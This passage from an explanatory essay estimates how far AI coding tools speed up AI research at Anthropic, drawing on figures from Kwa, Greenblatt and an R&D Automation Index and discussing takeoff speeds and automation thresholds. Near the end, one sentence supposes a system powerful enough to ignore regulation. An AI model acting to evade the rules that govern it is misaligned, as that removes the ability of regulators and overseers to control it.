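gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

In the model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as in the basic formula, researchers could at most double both and would have no reason to write eight times as much code. If they do write that much, either code can partly replace other work or much of the new code is of little use.

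The estimate hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must be coding 23 times as fast but spending only 17% of their time on code, which gives a gain of 2.75. If it is a good substitute, they code 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time on code, which gives a gain of 2.9. When he assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

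All these figures count a new line of code as equivalent to an old one of the same kind. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and the gain in research output falls to about 2 times. Researchers may also ask AI for things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate after these corrections is 2.5.

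As in Cotra's calculation, AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does. In one formula that Kwa cites, researchers' output is raised to the power of 0.55, so a 2.8-fold gain in output speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8. An eightfold rise in code can therefore accompany less than a doubling of the pace of research.

Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6 times for staff using Mythos Preview is lower than Kwa's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also gives 1.75 for engineering alone and presents both figures as low-confidence guesses. Code counts can't show whether Greenblatt's or Kwa's estimate is closer, because that depends on how useful the extra code is.

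### From under 1% to 26% of research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its research and development work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

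Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work, including the 26%, had reached at least level 3, where AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. No area had reached level 5.

Counting only work above a fixed level can make steady progress look sudden, just as all-or-nothing marking made emergent abilities look sudden. Suppose the levels of all tasks follow a bell curve that moves up at a constant pace. If 1% of tasks were at level 4 or above in February and 26% in August, the share would be 85% the next February and 99.7% the following August. The share would rise by 25, 59 and then 15 points, even though AI improved steadily. If the first share was 0.1%, which also counts as "under 1%", the share for the next February would be 96%.

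The 26% isn't the f in the speed-up formula either. Treating it as fully automated work gives a speed-up of 1.35, but people still have to supervise that work, and AI also saves time on tasks it doesn't lead. If AI-led tasks take a tenth of the human time they used to, the 64% at level 3 take half, and the rest take as long as before, the work goes 2.2 times as fast. If AI saves only a fifth of the time at level 3, the speed-up is 1.6. The same 26% share is therefore consistent with very different effects on the pace of research.

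### When a smooth score has abrupt consequences

Even if a jump comes from the scale, its effects may not be gradual. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the side of Mount Everest. No point is much higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is still far too steep to ski down safely. If AI's share of work rose smoothly from 20% to 100% in three years, governments and workers would still have very little time to adapt.

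Thresholds could make the effects more abrupt than the curve. Suppose a company has a task that takes a person an hour and costs $60, and AI can attempt it almost for free. Checking the attempt takes 15 minutes, and if it has failed, the person does the task from scratch. An uncaught mistake costs $1,200. As AI's success rate rises from 50% to 90% and then 98%, the average human time per task falls from 45 minutes to 21 and then 16. Above 98.7%, it becomes cheaper not to check, and the human time drops to zero. A rise from 98.6% to 98.8% would be invisible on most charts, but it would let the company run as many of these tasks as it liked without hiring anyone.

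Davidson suggests another reason for a late rush of automation. Companies often have to reorganise a job before AI can do part of it, and many may not bother until AI can do nearly all of it. Widespread partial automation would then become practical only shortly before full automation.

Different tasks, however, cross their thresholds at different times. In the example, checking stops being worthwhile at a success rate of 94% if an uncaught mistake costs $300, and at 99.9% if it costs $12,000. Across thousands of tasks and companies, many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. The company also doesn't suddenly save money when it stops checking, since at 98.7% it pays about $16 per task either way. It gains a lot only if a shortage of staff had been limiting the number of tasks.

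Davidson's simulations leave out delays in adopting AI, and he lengthens his estimates of takeoff by roughly 30%, partly to allow for them. But he notes that delays may be shorter for more capable systems. If so, the effects of several years of progress could arrive close together. In an extreme case, regulation would keep AI out of the economy until someone built a system powerful enough to ignore the rules.

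Bottlenecks can likewise delay the effects without making them gradual. At Anthropic, AI can write most of the code without making research several times faster, partly because people still have to review it. If AI became reliable enough to do the reviewing too, much of the delayed speed-up could arrive at once, limited by the computing power available for experiments.
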